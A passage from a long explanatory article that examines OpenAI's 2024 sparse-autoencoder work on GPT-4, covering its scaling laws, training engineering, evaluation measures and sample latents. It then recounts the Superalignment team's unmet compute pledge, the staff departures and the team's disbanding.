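The law also fails when *k* gets close to the number of dimensions in the residual stream, because copying the input then becomes trivial. This happened on GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. At *k* = 512, many of the trends relating error to *k* bent sharply, and adding latents helped much less. Many latents were also active on a large share of tokens, possibly because an autoencoder allowed so many active latents can do well by learning the few hundred directions along which activations vary most and using them all the time. Such a code is hardly sparse,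 and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

Even where the law holds, it is a poor guide to how many concepts a dictionary covers. OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents, but at *k* = 32 the law gives an error of 0.25 for a billion latents and 0.22 for a trillion. The extra latents seem to add little because the law describes average error, which rare concepts barely affect. If a concept appears on one token in ten million, a latent that removed all the error on those tokens would lower the average by no more than about one ten-millionth. A dictionary could therefore gain many such latents with almost no change in its error.

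### The error that more latents do not remove

At *k* = 32, the floor accounts for two-thirds of the error that the law predicts for 16.8 million latents. Formulas with a floor fitted the data substantially better for both L(C) and L(N), although Gao and colleagues had not expected one. Language models have a floor because text is partly unpredictable, even to a perfect model, but an autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, and a large enough dictionary can do that perfectly. Alec Radford, a co-author of the paper, had suggested including a floor in the formulas.

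"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" hypothesizes that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure. As an autoencoder gets more latents, its error can fall quickly on well-structured components but falls more slowly on poorly structured ones. Some of the mixture may be pure noise, with no recurring directions for latents to learn. The error on that noise would fall so slowly that it would look like a floor.

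OpenAI's researchers tested part of this idea by training autoencoders with *k* = 32 on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for the activations of GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at an exponent of −0.26 and about 34 million times as many at −0.04. The experiment shows that noise could produce something very like a floor, but not that GPT-4's activations contain that much noise.

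If noise is the cause, the floor is not strictly constant. With an exponent of −0.04, it would fall by about 30% between 131,072 latents and a billion, from 0.20 to 0.14, and the law's figure of 0.25 for a billion latents would be too high. But noise would probably be even harder to reconstruct in a residual stream wider than GPT-2 small's, so the improvement might be smaller.

The two scaling laws also have different floors, 0.09 for L(C) and 0.20 for the joint law at *k* = 32. An autoencoder with unlimited compute could have unlimited latents and train to convergence, so the floors ought to match for the same *k*. A higher *k* in the L(C) runs could explain some of the gap, but the joint law's floor is still about 0.16 at *k* = 512. At least one of the estimates is probably quite inaccurate. Treating the 0.20 as a measurement of how much of GPT-4's activity is noise would be a mistake.

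Gao and colleagues also suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure. In replies to readers, they give the example of circular features, which sparse autoencoders may be unable to capture efficiently. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle. Two latents with positive and negative values could describe any point on it, but the latents in these autoencoders can only be positive or zero. The autoencoder therefore needs several latents to cover the circle, and may need many to do so accurately with few active at once.

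The cause of the error floor matters for safety. If the floor is noise, an autoencoder loses nothing by leaving it out, but if it is structure that latents copy badly, the missing part may include something the model uses, and adding latents would recover it very slowly. The scaling laws can't be used to tell which is true, because the error would hardly fall in either case.

### Larger subject models

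The laws so far describe autoencoders trained on GPT-4. To see how the subject model's size affects scaling, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with *k* = 32 on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. These ranged from a model trained with about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute to GPT-4 itself. Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error. Their exponent was also worse, so each increase in the number of latents lowered the error by less.

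Because of the worse exponent, the gap between small and large subject models widens as researchers aim for lower error. In fits from elsewhere in the paper, halving the error on GPT-2 small takes about 14 times as many latents, with an exponent of −0.26. On GPT-4 at *k* = 32, halving just the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many, with an exponent of −0.163. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than size and Gao and colleagues fitted them separately.

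Larger models may contain more features, as OpenAI had assumed, but holding *k* at 32 also puts them at a disadvantage. A larger model usually has a wider residual stream and may represent more things on each token, so 32 latents would cover a smaller share of them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more features in total from the effect of having more active at once. If having more active at once is a large part of the problem, researchers could raise *k* along with the size of the subject model, although each token would then be harder to interpret because more latents would be active.

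The result is discouraging for interpreting future models with the same method, because a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to keep the error the same. Under the law for GPT-4, training a billion latents to convergence would take about 850 times as much compute as training 16.8 million.

### Training 16 million latents

Gao and colleagues trained the largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They chose a layer near the end because it should contain many features, but avoided the last layers because those specialize in predicting the next token and early results from the last layer of GPT-2 small had been worse. On GPT-2 small, the autoencoders' error was lowest in the early layers and rose until near the end, so the numbers for GPT-4 may not carry over to its other layers.

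GPT-4 read the text in pieces of 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short to bring out the model's most interesting behavior. A latent that responds to an argument developed over several pages, or to a plan the model follows through a long conversation, would have had little chance to form. The error would probably also be higher on longer texts, since later tokens are harder to reconstruct.

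Earlier work had used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, far smaller than OpenAI's usual 131,072. At OpenAI's batch size, training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 updates. Large batches let many GPUs work in parallel and spend less time exchanging data. On GPT-2 small, batch size made little difference to the error at convergence once the other settings were right, but it substantially affected L(C), the error reached with a given amount of compute.

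OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's residual stream. If it were 12,288, the width of GPT-3, the encoder would have 16.8 million × 12,288 weights, or about 206 billion, and the decoder would have the same number. The autoencoder for this one layer of GPT-4 would then have about 412 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3 and more than most language models of the time.

At four bytes each, those weights take up about 1.6 terabytes. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, and OpenAI also kept a running average of the weights themselves, which made training slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. These averages bring the total to about 6.6 terabytes, while a high-end GPU of the time typically had 80 gigabytes of memory. The encoder's outputs take up even more space, because a batch of 131,072 tokens produces 2.2 trillion of them, over five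 times the number of weights.

OpenAI therefore split the autoencoder into 512 parts, a technique called sharding. Each part held 32,768 latents, as many as a whole autoencoder in some of the smaller experiments. At the assumed width, the weights and running averages for one part take up about 13 gigabytes, which fits easily on one GPU. Two common ways of spreading a model over many GPUs, pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, were unsuitable because they take advantage of a model's many layers, and an autoencoder has only an encoder and a decoder.

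Sharding makes TopK harder because the *k* largest latents for a token could be in any of the parts. Each part first finds its own largest outputs. The parts then exchange these candidates, keep the *k* largest overall, and set the rest to zero. If *k* were 32 and every part sent 32 candidates, they would exchange 16,384 numbers per token to select 32. OpenAI reduced this by limiting how many candidates each part could send. In principle, the limit could exclude a latent that belonged in the top *k* if too many of the top *k* were in one part.

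OpenAI also wrote custom GPU kernels, or low-level programs, to avoid multiplying by zeros. A straightforward training step involves six large matrix multiplications that each take about the same amount of compute. One computes the encoder's outputs and another reconstructs the input. The other four compute the gradients for the decoder, the latents, the encoder and the offset b_pre.

Only the first of the six operations, computing the latents, has to involve all of them. The decoder reconstructs the input using only the columns of the *k* active latents, which with *k* = 32 is about one column in 524,000. The gradients for the decoder, the latents and the encoder also need only the active latents. For b_pre, OpenAI summed the gradients over the whole batch before multiplying, which replaced a very large multiplication with a small one. The last five operations then take almost no compute,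 and in theory training runs up to six times faster.

Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, though the gap also reflects their other improvements. The encoder still took up much of the compute. They hoped to reduce this with a mixture of experts, a design in which a small network chooses which parts of a larger one to run on each input. Such an encoder would not have to compute every latent for every token, which would make much larger dictionaries feasible.

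Settings that work for a small autoencoder can fail in a large one. Gao and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on small autoencoders and extrapolated the trend. Under the 1/√n rule, where n is the number of latents, going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million lowers the largest usable rate by a factor of about 11. On GPT-4 they also had to use gradient clipping, which limits the size of any one update, because training otherwise became unstable at higher learning rates. For some of the largest runs, they lowered a small constant in the Adam optimizer to keep it from interfering with very small gradients. They said they had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings before launching the big run, and they described the engineering needed to scale up autoencoders as a big part of the paper's contribution.

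### Stopping before convergence

The 16-million-latent run did not reach convergence. Gao and colleagues cite compute constraints, without explaining why compute was short, and say they did not have time to train the autoencoder on as many tokens as L(N) requires.

Smaller runs allow a rough estimate of how far the 16-million-latent run was from convergence. In a sweep of learning rates, autoencoders with 65,536 latents took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, with lower rates generally taking longer. If the number of tokens needed grows as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, an autoencoder with 16.8 million latents needs 37 times as many, or between 74 and 290 billion. The actual run used 40 billion, which would be between a seventh and a little over half of what it needed. The true figure could lie outside this range, since the estimate extends the rule to an autoencoder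 256 times larger and convergence also depends on the subject model.

An autoencoder can be good even if it hasn't converged. Gao and colleagues thought the ideal training budget was smaller than the one for L(N), and training on the last tokens before convergence brings little improvement for the compute it uses. Stopping early might have been reasonable if the only aim had been to get a useful dictionary for GPT-4.

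However, it weakens the run as a test of the scaling laws. The paper plots the autoencoder's best checkpoint, a saved copy from during training, next to the L(N) curve, but Gao and colleagues could not include it in the series that the curve describes. If its error is higher than the curve predicts, either the law fails at that size or the autoencoder needed more training, and there is no way to tell which from this run. OpenAI announced that its method scaled smoothly and predictably, but the evidence for error at convergence comes from much smaller autoencoders. The big run was still an achievement, because it showed that the method works with 16 million latents without training collapsing or most of the latents dying.

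Gao and colleagues also don't give the value of *k* for the run, so its error is hard to compare with the joint law's predictions. For a converged autoencoder of this size, the law predicts an error of 0.30 with *k* = 32 and 0.23 with *k* = 128.

Stopping before convergence may have affected the latents as well as the copies. Gao and colleagues tested whether single latents could pick out known concepts, such as the language of a text. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder, such latents began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run, and scores on the test improved throughout training. Some latents might have picked out concepts more accurately if the run had continued, though nobody knows how many. Longer training might also have changed OpenAI's best-known result from the run, which is that when GPT-4 has to use the autoencoder's copies, it predicts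 text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

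## How the autoencoders were evaluated

Gao and colleagues judged their autoencoders by four measures, one of which produced the comparison with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. They could not rely on reconstruction error, because an infinitely wide autoencoder with *k* = 1 would reconstruct everything perfectly but explain nothing. They wanted latents that were useful for tasks such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer or steering it, which means adding or subtracting a latent's direction to change the model's output.

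| Measure | Question | Results for |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | How well does the model predict text from the reconstruction? | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 |
| Probe loss | Does any single latent pick out a concept researchers expected? | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 |
| Explainability | Does a simple pattern match the latent's activity, no more and no less? | GPT-2 small |
| Ablation sparsity | Does removing a latent change only a few of the model's predictions? | GPT-2 small |

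Gao and colleagues concluded that all of these measures generally improve as autoencoders get more latents. For explainability and ablation sparsity, the evidence comes only from GPT-2 small, a far smaller and weaker model than GPT-4.

### Downstream loss

When the subject model predicts text using the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of its original activations, any increase in its loss measures the effect of what the autoencoder left out. The increase depends on which information is lost as well as how much, so a small error can raise the loss substantially and a large one may not raise it at all.

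A copy with lower error can do more harm to the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders copy the first token of a text with unusually low normalized error, yet in most layers using that copy harms predictions more than using copies of later tokens. Autoencoders for the last two layers also have lower error than those for the layers just before them but do more harm. When autoencoders share the same *k* and differ only in size, however, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between error and extra loss. Error is therefore a reasonable guide to downstream loss only within one family of autoencoders.

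A raw loss is hard to interpret, so earlier papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, converted it to a percentage:

score = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss when researchers set the activations to zero. The 16-million-latent autoencoder scores 98.2%, but against a weak baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 erases everything the model has computed about the text, including which words are in it, so almost any reconstruction does much better. The score makes more sense for a single layer of neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, because zeroing that layer leaves the rest of the stream intact.

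A reconstruction can score a high percentage even when it makes the model's predictions much worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-4's normal loss is 2 and its loss with a zeroed stream is 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, and the typical probability that the model gives the correct next token falls from 13.5% to 11.3%. A reconstruction with a loss of 3 would cut that probability to 5% and still score 90%.

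Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss. For GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent autoencoder, this was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The two figures can differ so much for the same reconstruction because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a small rise in loss can cancel the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

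The 10% figure is more informative, but it doesn't mean that the autoencoder captures a tenth of GPT-4's behavior, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do a great deal. GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted also isn't equivalent to that smaller model, since two models with the same average loss can fail at different things. Those differences matter a lot for safety work. If the autoencoder mostly loses rare or difficult abilities, it loses what makes a frontier model worth inspecting, yet the average loss over ordinary text would barely change.

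The figure also covers only one layer and short texts. Replacing the activations at many layers at once would presumably degrade the model's performance more, while training the autoencoder to convergence might have degraded it less. Downstream loss has the same basic flaw as reconstruction error, because the infinitely wide autoencoder with *k* = 1 would score perfectly on both.

### Probes for known concepts

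The probe measure tests whether an autoencoder has found concepts that researchers already expect a language model to represent. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes/no tasks. Nine are about which European language a text is in, and 21 involve common two-word phrases such as "blood pressure" and "social security". Others are about whether an Amazon review is positive, whether a comment is toxic, whether a person is alive or works as a politician, and whether GPT-2 wrote a passage. Several come from tests of ethical judgment and common sense.

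For each task, they try to predict the answer from one latent at a time. If z_i is the encoder's output for latent *i*, the predicted probability of a "yes" is p = σ(wz_i + b), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to the data. With y = 1 for "yes" and y = 0 for "no", the result for the task is

min over i, w, b of E[−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

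A latent that carries no information about an evenly split task has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that always gives the right answer 90% probability has a loss of 0.11. The final probe loss is the average of the best latent's loss on each of the 61 tasks. Using only one latent per task makes the test strict, since a combination of many latents could predict the answer even if none of them stood for the concept.

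On GPT-4, the best single entries of the residual stream, used without any autoencoder, gave an average of 0.600, and the autoencoders did better. On GPT-2 small, both TopK and ReLU autoencoders did substantially better than the residual stream entries, and TopK generally did better than ReLU. Raising *k* improved the results at first but eventually made them worse.

Part of the gain could come from having more candidates. The best of 16.8 million latents will tend to beat the best of several thousand stream entries even if the latents point in random directions, so a stricter baseline would use an equal number of random directions. But the number of candidates can't explain the whole gain, because the scores on GPT-4 kept improving during training while the number of latents stayed the same. Training never used the task labels, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that learning to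 copy activations sparsely also produces some recognizable concepts.

The probe score depends on at most 61 latents, one per task, so the other 16 million or so could be meaningless without changing it. The probes also use the encoder's output before TopK is applied, so a latent can count toward the score on texts where it would never be among the *k* largest.

Gao and colleagues' own main objection was that the measure makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. GPT-4 may have no single feature for being a politician, in which case a bad result would not indicate a flaw in the autoencoder. A fixed list of tasks also can't measure whether the autoencoder finds concepts that nobody thought to include, and finding such concepts is one of the main attractions of the method. They also considered the measure quite noisy and wanted more and better tasks.

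### Precision and recall

Most latents match none of the 61 tasks, so someone has to work out what they respond to. A good explanation has high recall, meaning it covers most of the places where the latent is active, and high precision, meaning the latent is active in most of the places the explanation covers. People easily forget about precision when they look only at examples where the latent is active.

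The explanation "stop" is too broad for the unit active on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Its recall is perfect, but if only one "stop" in twenty follows "don't" or "can't", its precision is 5%. It still did well on the score from OpenAI's neuron project, which depended mostly on recall. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because latents become rarer and more specific. For example, "mathematics" would have excellent recall but low precision as an explanation for a latent that responds only to algebraic rings.

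Measuring precision takes an extremely large amount of computation when GPT-4 has to simulate each latent from a written explanation. A specific latent is inactive on nearly all text, so GPT-4 would have to process a lot of text to find the places where the explanation wrongly predicts activity. Gao and colleagues therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that Foote and colleagues published in 2023 and that takes much less computation. Its explanations are short sequences of tokens, some of which can be wildcards.

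Suppose a latent is active on "and" in the sentence "She invited both cousins and neighbors". Neuron to Graph first finds the shortest stretch of text ending at "and" that keeps the latent at at least half its original strength. This might be "both cousins and". It then replaces each token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent stays active without "cousins", that position becomes a wildcard, and the pattern is "both", any token, "and". Adding padding at the front shows whether the latent's activity depends on position in the text. The method repeats this for up to 16 examples, combines the patterns, and measures recall on up to 16 others.

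The results vary widely between latents. One latent in the paper, active mainly in passages about pranks and puns, got an explanation with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another, active inside dates, times and serial numbers, got one with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. A person could describe the second latent in a few words, but no short list of literal patterns covers all the digits it responds to.

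On GPT-2 small, latents were easiest to explain in autoencoders with many latents and a low *k*. Explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious activations. A ReLU latent can be weakly active on unrelated text in ways no simple pattern would predict, while TopK sets most of these weak activations to zero.

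One autoencoder, with only 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, scored misleadingly well because many of its latents were active so often that a pattern matching nearly everything was correct most of the time. Precision and recall depend only on whether a latent is active, so they don't reflect whether an explanation predicts when the activity is strong. Gao and colleagues also tried the older GPT-4 explanations on 400 random latents from each of many GPT-2 small autoencoders. Those scores reflected the overly active latents to some extent but otherwise showed no clear trend.

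Neuron to Graph captures only very simple patterns, which limits it most on the latents researchers care about. A latent that responds to one idea in ten languages would score poorly, even though the idea can be described in one sentence. The method is better suited to GPT-2 small, especially its early layers, where latents were easier to explain with token patterns than in later layers.

### Running GPT-2 on explanations

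An autoencoder can have low downstream loss even if its latents are impossible to understand, or have latents with good explanations that account for little of the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues combined the two measures by asking how well a model performs if it keeps only the part that people can explain.

They explained every latent of an autoencoder with Neuron to Graph and used the explanations to predict the latents' values on new text. The decoder then turned these predicted values into a reconstruction, which GPT-2 small had to use in place of its own activations. If s is a predicted value and a the true one, they multiply s by a constant c chosen to make the average of (a − cs)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

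c = E[sa] / E[s²]

An explanation that is often wrong gets a small c, so it contributes little. The test also penalizes mistakes according to how much they affect the model's output, so a false prediction that barely changes the output carries almost no penalty, while missing a latent that is active all the time carries a large one.

Larger and sparser autoencoders did better. In the best case, GPT-2 small running on explanations predicted text better than a bigram model, a low bar for a neural network because a bigram model guesses the next token from the current one alone. Gao and colleagues said little more about the result in the original 2024 paper. In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they added that these explanations left most of the autoencoder's reconstruction unexplained.

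This is the most demanding of OpenAI's tests, because an autoencoder can't pass it just by reconstructing activations accurately or having a few interpretable latents. The poor result may be due more to Neuron to Graph's explanations than to the latents. Better explanations might recover much more of the model's performance, but Gao and colleagues couldn't test this because generating them would have taken too much compute.

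### Effects of removing a latent

Ablation sparsity measures the downstream effects of a latent, while explanations and probes deal with what activates it. If a model's computations are sparse, removing one real feature should change only a few of its predictions.

Gao and colleagues tested this on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They removed the active latents on a token one at a time and recorded the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives every token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. They did this for 16 positions, starting at the token itself. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at each position they subtracted the median change. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 804,000 changes for each latent they removed. If δ is the list of changes, the effective number of affected logits is

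(Σ|δ|)² / Σδ²

When *m* logits each change by δ and the others don't change, this equals (*m*δ)² / (*m*δ²) = *m*. Gao and colleagues divide the result by the total number of logits. Removing a latent affected an effective 10% to 14% of the logits, compared with 60% for removing a single entry of the residual stream. Random changes drawn from a bell curve would give 2/π, or about 64%, so by this measure removing a residual stream entry affects the logits almost as broadly as random changes would.

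The large contrast supports the idea that latents are more natural units than the entries of the stream. But 10% to 14% is still 80,000 to 113,000 logits, or 5,000 to 7,000 per position. Many of these changes may be too small to matter. For example, one change of 10 together with 100,000 changes of 0.01 gives an effective count of about 9,300 logits, even though a single logit accounts for nearly all the effect on the predictions.

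The measure gives a worse score to latents with broad effects, even when those effects are appropriate. Removing a latent for "this text is in French", for example, ought to change thousands of logits. The ratio also doesn't account for the overall size of the effect, so a latent that hardly matters can score as well as one the model depends on.

Ablation effects became sparser as *k* rose, but the trend reversed at *k* = 512. Explanations based on token patterns got worse as *k* rose. Later layers of GPT-2 small did better on probes and ablation sparsity, while earlier layers were easier to explain. More latents gave better results on all the measures, but the best *k* and layer depended on the measure. Gao and colleagues wrote that much more work was needed to learn which metrics track usefulness in practice, and the results of *SAEBench* later bore out this concern.

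### The GPT-4 latents OpenAI showed

Most readers in June 2024 judged the autoencoders by their latents. OpenAI's announcement showed a GPT-4 latent labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". The sample passages include a parent admitting that some days are terrible, a programmer conceding that all real software has warts, and a writer lamenting the corruption of churches. The label fits these well, but it fits less well with another passage, in which the writer marvels at the perfection and sharpness of what they see.

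The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* mentions other GPT-4 latents that respond to price increases, logs from training machine learning models, and algebraic rings. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's latents tended to be more complex than those of GPT-2 small, and that some responded to the same concept in several languages. These multilingual latents are encouraging because they can't be matching particular words.

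But somebody chose these examples. The online viewer also had a button that opened a random latent, and Willison, who explored the viewer on the day of the release, said the most interesting latent he had found was number 5140. It seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about one's prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. All three may involve reporting to an authority, or the latent may mix unrelated things just as neurons do. A plausible label is weak evidence that a latent represents a single concept, because a person can nearly always think of some link between three passages.

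The paper's appendix shows three hand-picked latents and three random ones but doesn't name the subject model. One of the hand-picked latents is active on "ratify" and related words in English, Danish and French, both in its strongest activations and in a random sample of them. One of the random latents is clearly active on the word "academy" across languages, and another is active mostly in computer code, often in comments. The third's strongest activations come largely from technical descriptions of devices, but its random sample also includes text about a toy with a turret and about the effects of a brain chemical on cognition.

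Looking only at the strongest activations can make a latent seem much more specific than it is. One latent for GPT-2 small is active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations are mostly on repetitive text, such as lists of dates and chess moves, but a random sample of its activations appears unrelated to repetition. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same concern about a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits only when the latent is very active, which is less than 10% of the time it is active, by a rough reading of Anthropic's graph.

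The evidence that latents are interpretable is stronger for GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues judged that most of its latents seemed interpretable even on random activations, and that removing them usually had predictable effects. One latent is active inside quotation marks, especially nested ones, and makes the model more likely to close them. Another is active when an unexpected token breaks a repeated sequence, and makes further breaks more likely.

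Gao and colleagues also searched GPT-2 small for latents relevant to safety. They used a handwritten prompt and the gradient of the model's predictions to find the latents that most influenced those predictions, and quickly found latents for profanity and for sexual content involving children. Forcing the profanity latent to negative values made the model swear much less, although it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt. Like Cunningham and colleagues' removal of the apostrophe latent, this intervention is better evidence of what a latent does than a label is. Gao and colleagues report no such experiment on GPT-4.

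In its announcement, OpenAI called the 16 million latents "oft-interpretable", but acknowledged that many latents were active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They gave no percentage. They thought better techniques, more latents and more training tokens might solve the problem.

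OpenAI also acknowledged a more basic problem, writing that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations". Without such a check, nobody can say what share of the 16 million latents represent real concepts, and a larger autoencoder would only produce more labels of unknown quality. In the short term, OpenAI hoped to use the features to monitor and steer its frontier models, and planned to test this. Success would have provided some check on the interpretations, since interventions based on a wrong label should fail.

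Even a correct label describes the model at only one point. OpenAI said much more work was needed to understand how GPT-4 computes its features and how later layers use them. In replies to readers, Gao and colleagues guessed that this would be hard because the result would probably be an enormous sparse network in which each part does "some really boring tiny thing".

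## The Superalignment team's compute, departures and disbanding

Compute constraints kept Gao and colleagues from training their largest autoencoder to convergence. Three weeks before they published, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a leader of their team, said that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI may have kept the autoencoder project short of compute too, but nearly all the evidence about the shortage concerns the Superalignment team as a whole, which had several lines of research, rather than the interpretability group specifically.

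### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Its leaders were Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist. They set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

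Under this plan, the team would need to check an automated researcher before trusting it, partly by using interpretability to search automatically for "problematic internals". The neuron explanations of May 2023 were an early attempt at this kind of search, and the autoencoders were a continuation of that work.

The announcement contains two versions of the compute pledge. In the summary at the top, OpenAI introduces the new team and dedicates 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it says it will use the 20% "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but adds that it expects many teams to contribute. The summary suggests that the team would get the compute, but the longer version could be read as letting other teams use some of it.

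The words "to date" also limit the promise to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, an amount the announcement doesn't disclose. The pledge therefore becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grows. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 500 two years later, the promised 20 units would be 4% of the total. Many people missed this. A year later, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five US senators asked about a commitment of 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources" without mentioning a cutoff date.

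The timing was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never got clear metrics for calculating the 20%, and gave three possible interpretations of the figure. The table shows what each would mean if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
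| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% at first, most of it in the last year | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

In the first reading, the secured compute is a set of machines, and the team can use a fifth of them every year. In the other two, it is a fixed quantity that the team can use up only once. This is why the totals differ by a factor of four.

OpenAI disbanded the team after little more than ten months. On the last reading, it could have provided only 1% in that time and still kept its pledge, because the four years do not end until July 2027. So nobody could have proved in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the literal pledge. But a pledge that lets OpenAI provide almost nothing for three years is of little use to a team with four years to finish its work, and it's hard to believe that the researchers who joined in 2023 understood it that way.

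### The board crisis and the first departures

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff rebelled. By 20 November, Sutskever had said that he "deeply regrets" his part in it and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). OpenAI soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

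Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but never returned to work. According to some reports, he still led the Superalignment team remotely. But Kahn's sources said Sutskever had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and no role in directing it. If they are right, Leike led the team without him for its last six months, which included the release of Transformer Debugger and probably much of the work on the GPT-4 autoencoder.

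The same sources thought Sutskever's absence affected the team's compute. He had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its share.

The team continued to publish research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But according to one source, the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn did not report what those ideas were.

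People started to leave early in 2024. The first person known to leave from the interpretability side was William Saunders, who managed the work on Transformer Debugger. He resigned on 15 February, about a month before OpenAI released the tool. Gao and colleagues also thank him for writing an early version of the software for viewing the autoencoders' latents.

In April, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, an account he disputes. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team and had contributed to the announcement of the pledge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit the same month and told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". By 21 May, Kahn counted at least six recent departures among OpenAI's safety researchers, besides Leike and Sutskever. They came from different teams, so the number doesn't measure the Superalignment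 team's losses.

### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers with new projects could request "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their budget. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team's budget never came close to the promised 20%, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

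The phrase "never close to 20%" is imprecise. If the pledge meant 5% a year, a team that got 5% in its first year would have received its full share for that year and still been far below 20%. Kahn's sources gave no percentage, number of GPUs or list of rejected projects, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had 1% of the secured compute or 10%.

The sources also disagreed about when the problems began. Five supported Leike's account and said that the problems got worse after the board crisis. One objected that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both could be true if the shortage started early and then got worse. But if the team was already short of compute while Sutskever was still working there and on the board, the loss of his influence can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI may never have intended to provide 20% in the first year, or demand for GPUs elsewhere in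 the company may have been too high from the start.

These people had good reason to remain anonymous. Some feared for their jobs and others for their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it, or who even acknowledged that the clause existed. After Vox revealed this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

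All the sources described the dispute from the team's side. Research groups at AI companies want more GPUs than they get, so refused requests alone would prove little. The complaint is serious because OpenAI had publicly promised the team compute, and Kahn's sources agreed that it had not provided anything near the promised amount.

Flex requests could well have mattered to the autoencoder project because, although most of its experiments were small, the 16-million-latent run needed many GPUs at once, which is hard to fit into a fixed quarterly budget. Neither OpenAI nor Kahn's sources have said how much compute the interpretability group asked for, how much it received, or whether any of the rejected requests were for autoencoders.

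### The resignations and the end of the team

*Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported Sutskever's departure on the evening of 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial".

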